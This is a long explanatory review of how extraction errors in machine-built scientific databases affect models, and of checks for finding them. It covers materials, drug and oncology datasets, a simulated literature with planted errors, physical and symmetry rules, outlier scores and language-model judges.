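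A wrong pairing usually gives a compound the temperature of another magnet from the same sentence. Such a value is often plausible, so it distorts the model much less than a lost decimal point would. Other errors in the models may also have hidden the effect of the extra noise. For example, a random forest trained only on compounds' compositions cannot distinguish two crystal structures with the same formula, even if the data are clean.

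Merging the two extracted databases helped more than any choice about pairing. They shared only 694 compounds, so the merged set covered a much wider range of chemistry. Where both had a value, taking the median could reduce random errors, but not shared ones. Both extracted databases have an excess of Curie temperatures near 300 K that the curated database lacks. Gilligan and colleagues suggest that recent research may favour magnets that work near room temperature, or that the software sometimes records the measurement temperature as the Curie temperature.

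### Extra data for drug models

*Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, which added extracted records to a curated dataset. The records came from Starling, a system of language-model agents that searches 22.5 million PubMed papers and extracts records on a requested subject. Two leading language models checked samples of Starling's output and rejected less than 8% of the records on each subject.

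The researchers trained MiniMol, an existing model of molecular properties, on curated data alone and on curated data plus Starling's records. They tested it on the curated benchmark and on a new set that Starling had extracted. Two of the three properties are yes-or-no questions, scored by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The third property is the lethal dose, LD50, scored by mean absolute error on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better.

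| Property | Curated test, before | Curated test, after | Extracted test, before | Extracted test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed when swallowed (AUROC) | 0.692 | 0.779 | 0.768 | 0.821 |
| Enters the brain from the blood (AUROC) | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.768 | 0.890 |
| Lethal dose (error) | 0.602 | 0.575 | 0.650 | 0.641 |

Results on the extracted test data are weaker evidence because those data share any systematic errors with the added training data. But results on the curated test data also improved for two of the three properties and barely changed for the third. At this error rate, the benefit of more data seems to have outweighed the harm from wrong records.

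Much of the benefit came from covering neglected kinds of molecules. Some drugs diffuse passively into the brain, while proteins carry others in. For drugs carried by proteins, the model trained only on curated data scored 0.443, no better than guessing. Adding Starling's records raised this to 0.693. For drugs that diffuse passively, the score rose less, from 0.665 to 0.728. The experiment did not compare Starling's records with a corrected version, so it does not show how much better the models would be without the remaining errors.

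### Lung-cancer studies repeated with software

Medical researchers often test whether a study reaches the same conclusion with machine-extracted data. In *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data*, Benedum, Sondhi and colleagues (2023) ran the same analyses twice on records from 186,313 patients with lung cancer, first using details that trained staff had read from the patients' notes, such as cancer stage and genetic test results, and then using the same details extracted by machine-learning models.

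One analysis tested whether patients whose tumours had a rare change in the ROS1 gene lived longer than other patients. Another compared two drug combinations. The results are hazard ratios, which compare death rates between two groups. A ratio below 1 means the death rate was lower among patients with the gene change or those given the larger drug combination. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

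| Analysis | Data extracted by people | Data extracted by software |
|---|---|---|
| ROS1, unadjusted | 0.60 (0.52–0.69) | 0.63 (0.55–0.73) |
| ROS1, adjusted for other differences | 0.91 (0.74–1.12) | 0.97 (0.76–1.24) |
| Drug combinations | 0.90 (0.75–1.08) | 0.88 (0.74–1.06) |

Benedum and colleagues report that the results differed by less than 8% and supported the same conclusions. The ratios did differ by less than 8%, but a percentage difference between ratios can make a change in the effect look small. In the adjusted ROS1 analysis, the estimated reduction in the death rate shrank from 9% to 3%. Both intervals are wide enough to include no effect, so neither estimate supports a firm conclusion.

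Random mistakes in assigning patients to groups would weaken a real difference between the groups, because each would contain some patients from the other. Both ROS1 estimates moved towards 1, as expected, but the drug comparison moved slightly away from 1.

Rare groups are especially sensitive to extraction errors. The staff-extracted data contained 349 patients with the ROS1 change and 27,478 without it. If software found all 349 but also misread 0.5% of the others as positive, it would add 137 false cases, and 28% of the "positive" group would be wrong. The actual software found 367 positive patients, 18 more than the staff did, but four fewer patients in its group had a recorded ROS1-targeting drug. The similar totals do not prove that the two groups contained the same people. Some of the additional patients may have been false positives, or the software may have missed some treatments.

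The test favoured the software in two ways. Flatiron Health, which built the models, employed the researchers and had trained the models on tens of thousands of labels made by its own staff. Benedum and colleagues note that they did not use a dataset independent of the models' development. Both versions also used the same dates of death, because the models did not extract them. The study therefore covers errors in selecting and describing patients, but not in the outcome.

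### Adding known errors

To measure the effect of errors alone, Manoj and colleagues created an artificial literature in which they knew every true value. It covers 400 materials, each with six numerical descriptors. A smooth formula determines most of the value of a material's property, and the rest is random variation that no model can predict from the descriptors. The materials appear in about 1,300 records. Coverage is uneven, as in real publishing, with just over half of the materials reported once and a few reported dozens of times.

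The researchers then corrupted some of the records with seven kinds of error. They shifted units, changed digits, swapped labels, assigned values to the wrong material, removed conditions, invented values and copied one wrong value into several reports. They trained a model based on decision trees and tested it against the true values of materials it had not seen. With 15% of the records wrong, the results, averaged over ten versions of the invented literature, were:

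| Training method | Mean error (decades) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free records only | 0.132 | 1.36 |
| All records, squared error | 0.175 | 1.50 |
| All records, one median per material | 0.171 | 1.48 |
| All records, Huber loss | 0.153 | 1.42 |
| Suspicious records given less weight | 0.140 | 1.38 |
| Suspicious records removed or repaired | 0.136 | 1.37 |

The errors increased the ordinary model's mean error by 32%, and cleaning the data removed nearly all of that increase. Taking a median for each material, a common precaution, hardly helped, because a median cannot correct the value for a material with only one report. Training with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, removed about half of the increase, but almost none when 30% of the records were wrong.

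Cleaning also did slight harm when the dataset had no errors. It flagged 4.5% of the records, and removing them raised the model's error from 0.132 to 0.139 decades. The value of cleaning therefore depends on how many errors the data contain, which builders of real databases often do not know.

The errors affected the highest values much more than average accuracy. With 15% of the records wrong, 89% of the twenty largest values were errors, and cleaning reduced that share to 1%. With 5% wrong, the share was 39%. These figures describe the recorded values that a researcher would see after sorting the database. A model that averages over similar materials would probably repeat some of these errors in weaker form, so the share of bad candidates among its top predictions could be lower.

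Manoj and colleagues caution that their percentages are not predictions for any real database. They chose the mix of errors to resemble their electro-optic data but did not estimate it from those data. Their six descriptors also explain the property better than real descriptors usually would, which helps both the model and the checks that use it to spot unusual records. The design favours cleaning in two other ways. In 40% of the reports, the target is exactly the product of two other quantities, which exposes many wrong values. The repair step also looks for values that are wrong by a power of ten, one of the kinds of error the researchers inserted.

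The largest shared errors in the benchmark are wrong values copied into two to four reports of a single material. It contains no errors that affect every paper on one family of materials, and such errors would be harder to detect.

The group has one comparable result from real data. When they skipped the step that compares reports from different papers, their electro-optic model's skill fell from 0.456 to 0.373. They define skill as one minus the model's error divided by the error of always predicting the average, so the model's error rose from 54% to 63% of that baseline, about a 15% increase. This supports the direction of the benchmark result. However, both scores come from cross-validation on extracted values, so part of the gain from comparing reports could reflect data that agree better with one another without being closer to the truth.

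*Predicting new superconductors and their critical temperatures using unsupervised machine learning* (Roter and Dordevic, 2020) examined 550 entries from SuperCon, the hand-collected Japanese database. The entries were for a copper oxide containing lanthanum and strontium, whose transition temperature follows a known curve as the strontium content changes. Many entries lay well off the curve. The paper estimated that up to 20% of the whole database could be wrong, and reported that removing the wrong entries improved the model's statistics, but gave no figures. Deleting points that do not fit an expected curve makes the remaining data easier to predict even if some of the deleted points were correct, so such gains need to be checked on independent test data.

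### Errors in the test data

Researchers often test a model on records from the same database that supplied its training data. Manoj and colleagues invented their literature, so they could compare this practice with a test against the true values. The true error was 0.175 decades for the ordinary model and 0.136 for the model trained on cleaned data. Against uncleaned records, the errors appeared to be 0.319 and 0.269. Errors in the test records added a similar amount to both scores, so the apparent benefit of cleaning fell from 22% to 16%. Scores against uncleaned records also varied three to five times as much between versions of the dataset, which would make a real improvement harder to distinguish from chance.

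Human-curated tests have this problem too. Jones and colleagues compared Starling's records with four curated datasets, for molecules on which Starling had at least three records. Where most of those records disagreed with the curated label, people read the papers to decide which was right. At least 5.5% of the labels were wrong in the lethal-dose dataset, 7.3% in the absorption dataset, 16.5% in one dataset on entry to the brain and 19.7% in another, B3DB. The true rates could be higher, because nobody checked the labels that Starling agreed with.

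On the same molecules, Starling's majority was wrong in at most 1.8% of cases. This comparison favours Starling because a majority of three or more records can outvote a single mistake. The higher rejection rates from the language-model checks suggest that single records are less reliable.

The 16.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the model's score of 0.916 on the same benchmark. Suppose a test has equal numbers of positive and negative labels, and a share e of each is wrong at random. Even a model that ranked every molecule correctly would score only

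AUROC = (1 − e)² + e(1 − e) = 1 − e

The first term covers pairs in which both labels are right, and the second covers pairs in which one is wrong. In the second case, the model is comparing two molecules of the same true class, so it succeeds half the time. With e = 0.165, the limit is about 0.84.

The molecules with three or more records may have worse labels than the rest of the benchmark, which would resolve the conflict. The errors may instead follow a pattern that also appears in the training data, so that the model scores well partly by repeating them. A model trained on better data could then score lower because it makes correct predictions where the benchmark's labels are wrong. The slight fall from 0.916 to 0.909 after adding Starling's records is therefore weak evidence that the records made the model worse.

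Researchers who predict new links in biomedical knowledge graphs have changed their tests because of such errors. They usually train a system on claims published before a certain date and check whether it predicts later ones. Tyagin and Safro used to draw the later claims from SemMedDB, the database of triples that SemRep extracted from abstracts, but *Dyport* (2024) describes that method as prone to noise from text mining. Their benchmark now accepts a link only if it also appears in a human-curated database.

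Tyagin and Safro's benchmark requires each link to be curated. Without this requirement, a model that has learned to confuse the same two genes that SemRep confuses could get credit for "predicting" SemRep's later mistakes. The requirement prevents most of this, but it also excludes true discoveries that curators have not yet entered. The benchmark still uses SemRep to find which concepts appear in each abstract, so SemRep's errors can affect the date and importance assigned to a link.

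### Chemists' habits

Sun and David argue that the main problem with models trained on the synthesis recipes is chemists' habits, not extraction errors. They argue that even a perfect copy of the published recipes would mostly teach a model what chemists usually do, which is often far from the best choice.

The models predict chemists' choices fairly well. In one study described by Sun and David, half of the predicted heating temperatures fell within 100 °C of the published ones, with an R² of about 0.5–0.6. The most useful input was the average melting point of the starting powders. Chemists have long followed Tamman's rule of heating a mixture above a third to a half of its ingredients' melting points, so the model may have learned this rule from the temperatures they chose. Heating times were harder to predict, with an R² of about 0.3, and Sun and David point out that many chemists leave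 the furnace on overnight.

Their main example is YBCO, a superconductor made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. Of the collection's 237 recipes for this family of materials, 80% use barium carbonate as the barium source. That route can take many hours, with pauses to grind and reheat the powder, while barium peroxide produces the superconductor in 25 minutes. Peroxide is less convenient to weigh because some of it turns into carbonate in air, but Sun and David attribute carbonate's popularity mainly to the habit of following earlier papers. A model trained on these recipes would recommend carbonate, and that answer would count as correct in a test against published recipes.

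The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Its 31,782 recipes cover 4,855 combinations of elements, and about a third of those combinations account for 80% of the recipes. Oxides make up 91.5% of the total. More accurate extraction would not change these proportions much.

Papers also rarely mention sensible attempts that failed, or details such as the season and the container used. Chemists told Sun and David that some oxynitrides are easier to make in winter than in summer, and that a metal container can produce a different crystal form of calcium carbonate than a plastic one does. Sun learned that a publishable recipe often takes 10 to 30 trials, so a collection of final recipes omits most of what the chemists found out.

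The most direct evidence for this view comes from a 2019 study by Jia and colleagues, which Sun and David cite. It examined metal oxides that chemists grow in hot water under pressure. Neither the popularity of an ingredient nor the conditions chemists had chosen were related to whether the reaction succeeded. Models trained on a smaller, more varied set of randomly chosen reactions did better than models trained on a larger set that people had selected, which repeated the same habits.

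Sun and David do not compare models trained on the original recipes with models trained on corrected ones, so their argument does not show how much the extraction errors matter. The temperature data do not show this either. If half of a model's predictions fall within 100 °C and its errors are normally distributed, the errors have a standard deviation of about 150 °C. This is close to the 140 °C standard deviation of the temperatures in the published recipes for one family of compounds, YBCO. But the variation among those recipes includes extraction errors as well as real differences between laboratories and between the compounds they made.

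The argument is strongest for synthesis recipes, which record people's decisions. A measured conductivity depends much less on habit, although habit still influences which materials people measure.

### Missing conditions

Missing information limits models of measured properties too. Jones and colleagues found that the route of administration explained 56% of the variation among lethal doses reported for the same molecule in animals. This variation appears as noise in a dataset that stores only the molecule and the dose. Among molecules with more than five records on brain entry or lethal dose, a third had at least two different outcomes that each appeared in 20% or more of the records.

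Measurements of a drug's potency have the same problem. Researchers often report potency as the concentration that halves the activity of the drug's target, but this value depends on the laboratory test. Manoj and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gregory Landrum and Sereina Riniker, which found that combining such values from different sources adds significant noise. As with the electro-optic records, the values can conflict even when all of them were copied correctly.

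Some of these conditions are reported in the papers, and better extraction can recover them. Starling, for instance, stores the dosing route and whether a patient had eaten. Software cannot recover a laboratory's humidity if nobody recorded it. Extracting more values without their conditions can also reduce the amount of usable information. After Manoj and colleagues improved their software, it found additional values in a paper on bismuth ferrite but not the conditions that distinguished them, and the usable information from that paper fell to zero.

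### What unusual recipes are worth

Sun and David found the recipe collection more useful for finding exceptions than for training models. Sun searched it for recipes with unexpected starting materials and found one for Sr₂FeMoO₆, an oxide of strontium, iron and molybdenum. The usual method mixes three simple ingredients at once. Strontium and molybdenum then react first and form a very stable compound, which uses up 93% of the energy available to drive the whole reaction. The recipe Sun found instead starts by combining strontium with iron, which uses only 25% of the energy and leaves enough for the final product to form in two hours.

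The collection contained 20 more recipes that followed a similar strategy. Sun and his colleagues turned this strategy into a general rule and tested it in a robotic laboratory on 35 known oxides. The indirect route often worked better than the usual one. Some of the best starting materials, such as LiPO₃ and LiBO₂, do not appear in the text-mined recipes, so a model trained on them would be very unlikely to suggest these materials.

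Searching the data for unusual recipes is more exposed to extraction errors than ordinary training is. Chung and colleagues examined the recipes with the most unusual heating temperatures and found that 85% were faulty. An unusual starting material could equally be a discovery or a misread sentence. Sun could tell the difference because each recipe included its source paper's identifier. The paper's text explained the strontium recipe, but the pipeline had not extracted that explanation.

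## Checks on individual records

Sun could open the source paper of one unusual recipe, but nobody can do that for every record in a large database. Builders therefore run automatic checks on each record and have people review only the ones that fail.

Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from the people who designed them. Manoj and colleagues devised the checks for their electro-optic database, chose the errors in their simulated literature and scored the results themselves, so an outside group needs to confirm their figures.

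### Finding the value in the source

The simplest check is to search the paper for the extracted number. Lu's superconductor pipeline requires a quotation from the paper with each value. It compares the quotation with the paper's text, ignoring typographic differences such as dash styles and words broken across lines, but still treats "39 K" and "39.5 K" as different. A quotation shorter than 24 characters needs more than a simple match, because a fragment like "Tc 200 K" would match any paper that prints that number.

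The pipeline also requires the text to connect the value to the material, by name or by an alias, and it looks for words that mark the value as a calculation. Together, these three checks rejected 659,252 values:

| Reason | Values rejected |
|---|---|
| No matching quotation in the paper | 644,438 |
| Not stated for this material | 13,121 |
| The sentence describes a calculation | 1,693 |

Very few of these were near-misses. The pipeline looked for up to ten properties of every material, but most papers report only a few of them, and Lu concludes that a value without a matching quotation was probably never in the paper. The counts for individual properties support this. Seven rarely reported properties, such as the energy gap and the critical current, each lost between 75,955 and 79,341 values, while the transition temperature, which almost every paper states, lost only 53,579. If the software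 had been misreading real numbers, the seven counts should vary with how often physicists report each property. Their similarity suggests that the software returned something for nearly every material, whatever the paper contained.

The total number of rejected values is also too large for all of them to have come from the records the pipeline proposed. With ten properties each, those 19,576 records could hold at most 195,760 values, so most of the rejected values presumably come from an earlier stage. The 14,814 values that failed for the other two reasons are closer to real near-misses. One example is the 39 K transition of magnesium diboride, which the model had attached to YBCO because the same paragraph mentioned both materials.

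Finding a record's number in the paper does not show that the number was interpreted correctly. The "110" that Manoj's software took from a crystal direction would pass, because it is in the paper. The search also has to run before unit conversion, because the garnet paper prints 1.2, not 0.0012. If the conversion to text dropped a decimal point, the quotation will still match the damaged text.

A related check is to have the extraction model cite the passage it used. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) gave every passage an identifier before extracting 3,942 experiments on breaking down PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. Of the model's 14,098 citations, 96.5% pointed to a real passage. Most of the others were identifiers the model had copied from the example in its instructions. A valid identifier shows only that the passage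 exists, so someone still has to check that it supports the value.

Matching facts to the right names has been hard to automate in biomedicine too. In 2022, Chen and colleagues trained models to find faulty gene-function labels by comparing them with abstracts. The better model found 40% of the labels attached to the wrong gene, and only 24% of its warnings about this error were correct. Replacing a gene with a close relative, such as elt-2 with elt-1, left the models' answers unchanged. Current language models may do better, but these results are a reason to check names separately.

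Manoj's pipeline combines checks like these with one symmetry rule in what the group calls a verification gate. The gate stopped 402 of 816 candidate values, rejecting some and holding others for review. Some values failed for several reasons:

| Reason | Values |
|---|---|
| Damaged, incomplete or unrecognised label | 195 |
| Property outside the database's scope | 137 |
| Quoted from another paper | 86 |
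| Missing condition | 27 |
| Property, label and unit do not fit together | 27 |
| Implausible size | 22 |
| Coefficient forbidden by crystal symmetry | 20 |
| Damaged text, or number not in the source | 17 |
| Not a measurement | 4 |

Not all 402 were errors. The 137 out-of-scope values belonged in a different database, and some of the unrecognised labels were only unusual notation. The 86 quoted values were a clearer danger, because each was an old measurement that would have been counted as new, often under the wrong material.

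### Physical limits and symmetry

Physical rules can expose a wrong value even if only one paper reports the property. For example, a battery electrode cannot store more charge than its active material allows:

Q = nF / 3.6M

An extracted battery capacity can be checked against the material's theoretical maximum, Q = nF/(3.6M), where Q is the capacity in milliampere-hours per gram, n is the number of electrons each formula unit exchanges, F is the Faraday constant (96,485 coulombs per mole) and M is the molar mass in grams per mole. For lithium iron phosphate, n = 1 and M ≈ 158 g/mol, so the limit is about 170 mAh/g. A record of 1,500 mAh/g must be wrong, but the check cannot detect that the software read 140 as 160, because both values are below the limit.

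In the PET data, the yield of a product cannot exceed the share of plastic that reacted. Only 28 of the 1,423 records with both numbers broke this rule. Bin Javaid and colleagues take this as a sign that the software rarely confuses the two quantities. It is weaker evidence that the numbers are accurate, since most misread yields would still be within the limit.

Wide limits let many errors through. Lu's pipeline accepts transition temperatures up to 200 K for everything except hydrides, so the false 175 K record for a cuprate passed. In Manoj's simulation, a range check never flagged a correct value but found only 38% of the unit errors. Narrower limits would find more errors but also reject more correct values. Chung and colleagues' comparison of heating temperatures with melting points was fairly narrow but still found only a small part of the faulty recipes.

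Crystal symmetry gives stricter rules. If rotating or reflecting a crystal leaves its structure unchanged, it must also leave its physical properties unchanged, which forces many coefficients to be zero. In crystals with the zinc-blende structure, such as indium phosphide, only the electro-optic coefficient r₄₁ and its two equivalents can be nonzero. Any nonzero value of r₁₁ recorded for indium phosphide must therefore be an error.

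Which coefficients the rule allows depends on the crystal structure and on how the axes are named. Barium titanate, for example, appears in Manoj's papers in three crystal forms. If a paper leaves the structure or the axes unclear, a forbidden coefficient is a reason to recheck the value rather than reject it.

The gate applied this rule only to zinc-blende crystals, so forbidden coefficients in other crystals got through. When Manoj and colleagues audited the 112 accepted values from three difficult papers, they found 30 defects. They then tried six simple checks that need no reference data:

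- symmetry rules for every crystal type
- whether the label could exist at all
- whether the stored number agreed with the text stored beside it
- a plausible range for stiffness
- conflicts between values from the same paper
- one equation linking three quantities

Together, the checks flagged 29 values: 21 of the 30 defects, five correct values, and three that did not match the reference but could not be proved wrong.

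The figure of 21 out of 30 overstates how well the checks work. Thirteen of the defects were counted because they broke the same rules that the checks test, such as by having a label that the crystal's symmetry forbids, so the checks were bound to find them. The other 17 were errors found by comparison with the reference, and the checks caught only eight of these. Of the nine they missed, seven were correct numbers under a wrong but permitted label, and two were unit errors.

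The checks are still worth running because they take almost no effort. Setting aside all 29 flagged values would leave 83, of which nine (11%) are known to be defective, compared with 27% before.

### Equations that link several quantities

Some papers report several properties that physics connects, so each value can be checked against the others. For example, the difference between a free and a clamped crystal's electro-optic coefficients follows from two other properties:

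r(free) = r(clamped) + p × d

Here r is the electro-optic coefficient, d measures how much a voltage deforms the crystal, and p measures how much deformation changes the way it bends light. The full equation sums the product over several directions.

The two sides will not agree exactly, because every measurement is uncertain. Manoj and colleagues therefore divide the difference between the reported and calculated values by the uncertainty of that difference. They flag the set of values if the result, z, is above 3 or below −3.

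For one coefficient of barium titanate, the paper reports 105.0 pm/V and the other properties imply 105.2, with an uncertainty of 11.6. The difference is negligible. If the software misplaced the decimal point and stored 10.5, z would be about (10.5 − 105.2)/11.6 = −8, far outside the limit. If it stored a value 10% too high, z would be only 0.9 and the check would miss the error.

The group tested 16 such equations on published data for barium titanate and potassium niobate, inserting ten realistic errors one at a time. Eight of the errors pushed at least one equation past the limit, but the 10% slip and a value taken from a neighbouring table cell did not. The equations that failed also helped to locate the error. For example, a wrong value for one potassium niobate coefficient broke exactly the four equations that contained it.

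The original data suited this test unusually well because the values had been fitted to agree with one another before publication. No equation had a z beyond ±0.17 before the errors were added. The test therefore provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary papers.

Few papers report every quantity needed to check a value with an equation. In the audit of extracted values, only one equation was usable. It implied 103 pm/V for a coefficient stored as 10.73, a ratio of nearly ten, suggesting a unit error. The check missed two similar errors because the necessary stiffness values were missing or mislabelled. In the simulation, 40% of the reports contained the extra quantities. The check found 82% of the errors in those reports but only 33% of all errors.

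The balanced chemical equations in the synthesis recipes are a check of the same kind.

### Agreement between papers

If several papers report the same property under the same conditions, a value far from the others is suspicious. Manoj and colleagues compare each value with the median rather than the average, which a large error would shift. They measure the spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median. They work with logarithms so that a tenfold difference has the same size whatever the values.

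Suppose seven papers report the conductivity of the garnet at room temperature as 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 3.0 and 120 mS/cm. The median is 1.2. On the logarithmic scale, the distances from it, in order of size, are 0, 0, 0.035, 0.038, 0.079, 0.398 and 2.000. The middle one is 0.038, so that is the MAD. Each value's score is

score = 0.6745 × (log value − log median) / MAD

The factor 0.6745 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the values follow a normal distribution. Manoj and colleagues flag scores above 3.5 or below −3.5:

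| Reported value (mS/cm) | Log distance from median | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.079 | −1.4 |
| 1.1 | −0.038 | −0.7 |
| 1.2 (two papers) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.035 | 0.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.398 | 7.1 |
| 120 | 2.000 | 35.7 |

The check flags 3.0 and 120. An ordinary test based on the mean and standard deviation would flag neither, because 120 inflates the standard deviation so much that it lies only 2.2 standard deviations from the mean. In a group of seven, no value can lie more than 2.27 standard deviations away.

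The 120 is exactly 100 times the median, which suggests that someone confused S/m with S/cm. That mistake doesn't explain the 3.0. The garnet may have been measured at 50 °C, in which case the value is correct but the record is missing the temperature.

The method also needs a minimum spread. If most papers copy the same 1.20 from one source, the MAD is zero and a valid 1.25 gets an infinite score. Manoj's simulation therefore never uses a MAD below 0.03, or about 7%. Lu's pipeline has a simpler rule that treats transition temperatures within 1 K of each other as the same. This tolerance is strict for a cuprate at 90 K but very loose for a material at 2 K.

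This check fails once copied errors form a majority, and automatic repair then corrupts the correct values. If four of the seven papers gave 120, the correct values near 1.2 would be almost exactly a hundredth of the median, so a program that repairs unit errors would multiply them by 100. Tracing quoted values to their origin would help, because ten papers that quote one measurement should count as one source.

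Comparing the values reported for the same material can't reveal an error if there is only one report, and if two reports disagree, it can't show which is wrong. In Manoj's simulation, this check found none of the errors in materials with one or two reports but 86% of those in materials with more than ten. Overall, it found 58% of errors, and 98% of the values it flagged were wrong.

### Predictions from similar materials

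A database's builders can check a value reported only once against the prediction of a model trained on other records. They split the records into, say, five parts and train on four to predict the fifth, so that the value being checked is never in the training data. They repeat this until every record has a prediction. A record is suspicious if its value is much further from the prediction than is typical.

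In the simulation, this check found 72% of the errors, more than any other single check, but only 84% of the values it flagged were wrong. Unlike the comparison between papers, it worked about equally well for materials with one report and with many. However, the simulated properties were easier to predict than most real ones. When Manoj and colleagues ran the check on 232 real electro-optic records, it flagged 20, and about half of those were legitimate. Most of the legitimate ones described only part of a crystal's response, while the model had learned mainly from total responses.

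Chung's group found a similar benefit in their human-curated data, where 11 of the 24 negative labels that a model disputed (46%) were wrong. For comparison, they checked 40 compounds that scored just below the model's threshold and the 30 with the lowest scores. Of those labels, 7.5% and 10% were wrong, so the model directed the curator to the labels most likely to be wrong.

True discoveries fail this check as errors do, because both lie far from the model's predictions. Suppose a model's median error is 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, or about 26%. The group's threshold then flags any material more than 3.3 times better than its prediction. A new electrolyte that conducts five times better than its relatives looks just like one with a misread value. Manoj and colleagues therefore advise against deleting any record because of a prediction alone.

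### A second language model as judge

A language model can check whether a paper's text supports a record, using information that a search for the number would miss, such as a footnote that applies to a whole table. The model needs the whole paper to do this. Lu found that a judge given only the source sentence rejects correct records, because that sentence doesn't show whether the material is named later in the paper.

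bin Javaid and colleagues extracted their PET data with GPT-5.6 Luna and used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They first tried the judge on 296 records from papers that people had already curated. A simpler program also compared these records with the curated data. People then reviewed 112 of them, including all those on which the judge and the program disagreed:

| Verdicts | Records reviewed | Judge agreed with people |
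|---|---|---|
| Judge and program both accepted | 49 | 49 |
| Judge and program disagreed | 51 | 43 |
| Judge and program both rejected | 12 | 4 |

The paper reports overall agreement of 96 out of 112, or 85.7%, and the last row follows from that total. Because the sample contains so many difficult cases, the judge was probably more accurate on the full set. If all 233 records that both accepted were correct, the judge was right on 280 of 296, or 95%.

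The last row is less encouraging, since people accepted eight of the 12 records that both automatic graders had rejected. The researchers recommend reviewing only the records on which the graders disagree. That would have saved a lot of work here but left those eight false rejections in place.

The judge could also propose corrections. Of the 120 that people reviewed, 59 fixed a real error, 57 replaced one acceptable value with another, and four were wrong. The paper accurately reports that 97% were "right or harmless", but that figure includes the 57 replacements, nearly half of the total, that fixed no error.

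On the full dataset, the judge accepted 67.5% of the records as written. The remaining 32.5% is not an error rate. The judge most often corrected the mass of catalyst (508) and solvent (327). Papers often state a mass once and then list only ratios in a table, so the software has to calculate the other masses.

A language-model judge is much less reliable when it lacks the necessary evidence. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. They calculated the correct answers from a database of 45,441 devices.

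| What the judge received | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Up to eight related passages, plus any database queries | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Only the question and the answer | 11.1% | 30.7% |

The related passages barely improved the verdicts. Many of the questions asked for a median or a count over many papers, which eight passages cannot provide. Checking one record against its own paper is easier, but a judge still lacks the evidence it needs when the record's value comes from a figure or supplementary file that it does not receive. The judge with passages estimated that 20.8% of the answers were right, close to the true 20.4%, because it accepted about as many wrong answers as it rejected right ones. A plausible total therefore does not show that the individual verdicts are correct.

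Judges may also share the extractor's mistakes, in which case they will probably accept them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

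Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. They made ten judges from five small open models by giving each model two styles of prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is roughly

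n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

The errors of three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Errors of leading models had little correlation with those of smaller open models, but the majority vote of the three leading models was still right on more of the pairs (93.3%) than that of a mixed panel of eleven (91.5%).

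A different type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for grading.

None of these three studies tested extraction, but the models that extracted data from the knee-surgery papers also tended to make errors on the same fields. In the PET study, both the extractor and the judge came from OpenAI. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that no automatic method can yet replace an expert in deciding whether an extracted value is correct.

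### Reviewing the most suspicious records first

Experts can check only a small part of a large database, so it matters which records they read first. Manoj and colleagues score each record on three checks, which use the equations, the comparison between papers and the model's prediction. They divide each score by the threshold for that check, and the largest result is the record's suspicion score. A suspicion score above 1 means at least one check has flagged the record, and reviewers start with the highest scores.

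In the simulation, 15% of the records were wrong. The checks performed as follows:

| Check | Share of errors found | Share of flagged records that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equations linking quantities | 33% | 99.8% |
| Agreement between papers | 58% | 98% |
| Prediction from similar materials | 72% | 84% |
| All checks combined, including range limits | 81% | 85% |

In a database of 10,000 records, this would mean finding about 1,215 of 1,500 errors and flagging about 214 correct records. The remaining 285 or so errors would make up 3.3% of the unflagged records. When only 5% of the simulated records were wrong, only 55% of the flagged records contained errors, because correct records greatly outnumbered wrong ones.

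Most of the remaining errors were plausible values. The combined checks found every unit error and at least 96% of swapped labels and lost conditions. They found 68% of invented values, 57% of misread digits and 55% of values assigned to the wrong material.

Reviewing the 10% of records with the highest suspicion scores uncovered 64% of all errors, and reviewing the top 15% uncovered 83%. For 10,000 records, the first 1,000 would contain about 960 errors and the next 500 about 285. The other 8,500 would contain only about 255, so a reviewer who kept going would open about 33 papers for each error found.

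Manoj and colleagues estimate that each check takes seconds if the record includes its page, table cell and quotation. That is plausible for a misread digit, but working out which sample a value belongs to can take far longer. Chung needed up to ten minutes per paper to extract synthesis conditions by hand.

### Deleting, repairing, holding or down-weighting

Once a check has flagged a value, the builders can down-weight it, which keeps it in the training data but reduces its influence. In their simulation, Manoj and colleagues gave each record with a suspicion score S above 1 a weight of 1/S².

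In the garnet example, the 3.0 has a suspicion score of 7.1/3.5 ≈ 2.0 and a weight of about 0.24. The 120 has a score of 10.2 and a weight of about 0.01. The table shows the average of the group, calculated from the logarithms:

| Treatment | Average (mS/cm) |
|---|---|
| Keep both values unchanged | 2.57 |
| Delete both | 1.16 |
| Repair 120 to 1.2 and hold 3.0 | 1.16 |
| Down-weight both | 1.22 |

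All three treatments bring the average close to the median. In the simulation, a model trained on down-weighted records was also almost as accurate as one trained after removal and repair. The choice of treatment matters more when the flagged value is correct.

Deleting a flagged value is simple, and it is reasonable when the value breaks a hard physical limit. But deleting every flagged value removes the exceptional materials that many users are looking for, and it leaves no record that the paper reported anything. Manoj and colleagues keep even rejected values on file, with the reason for the rejection.

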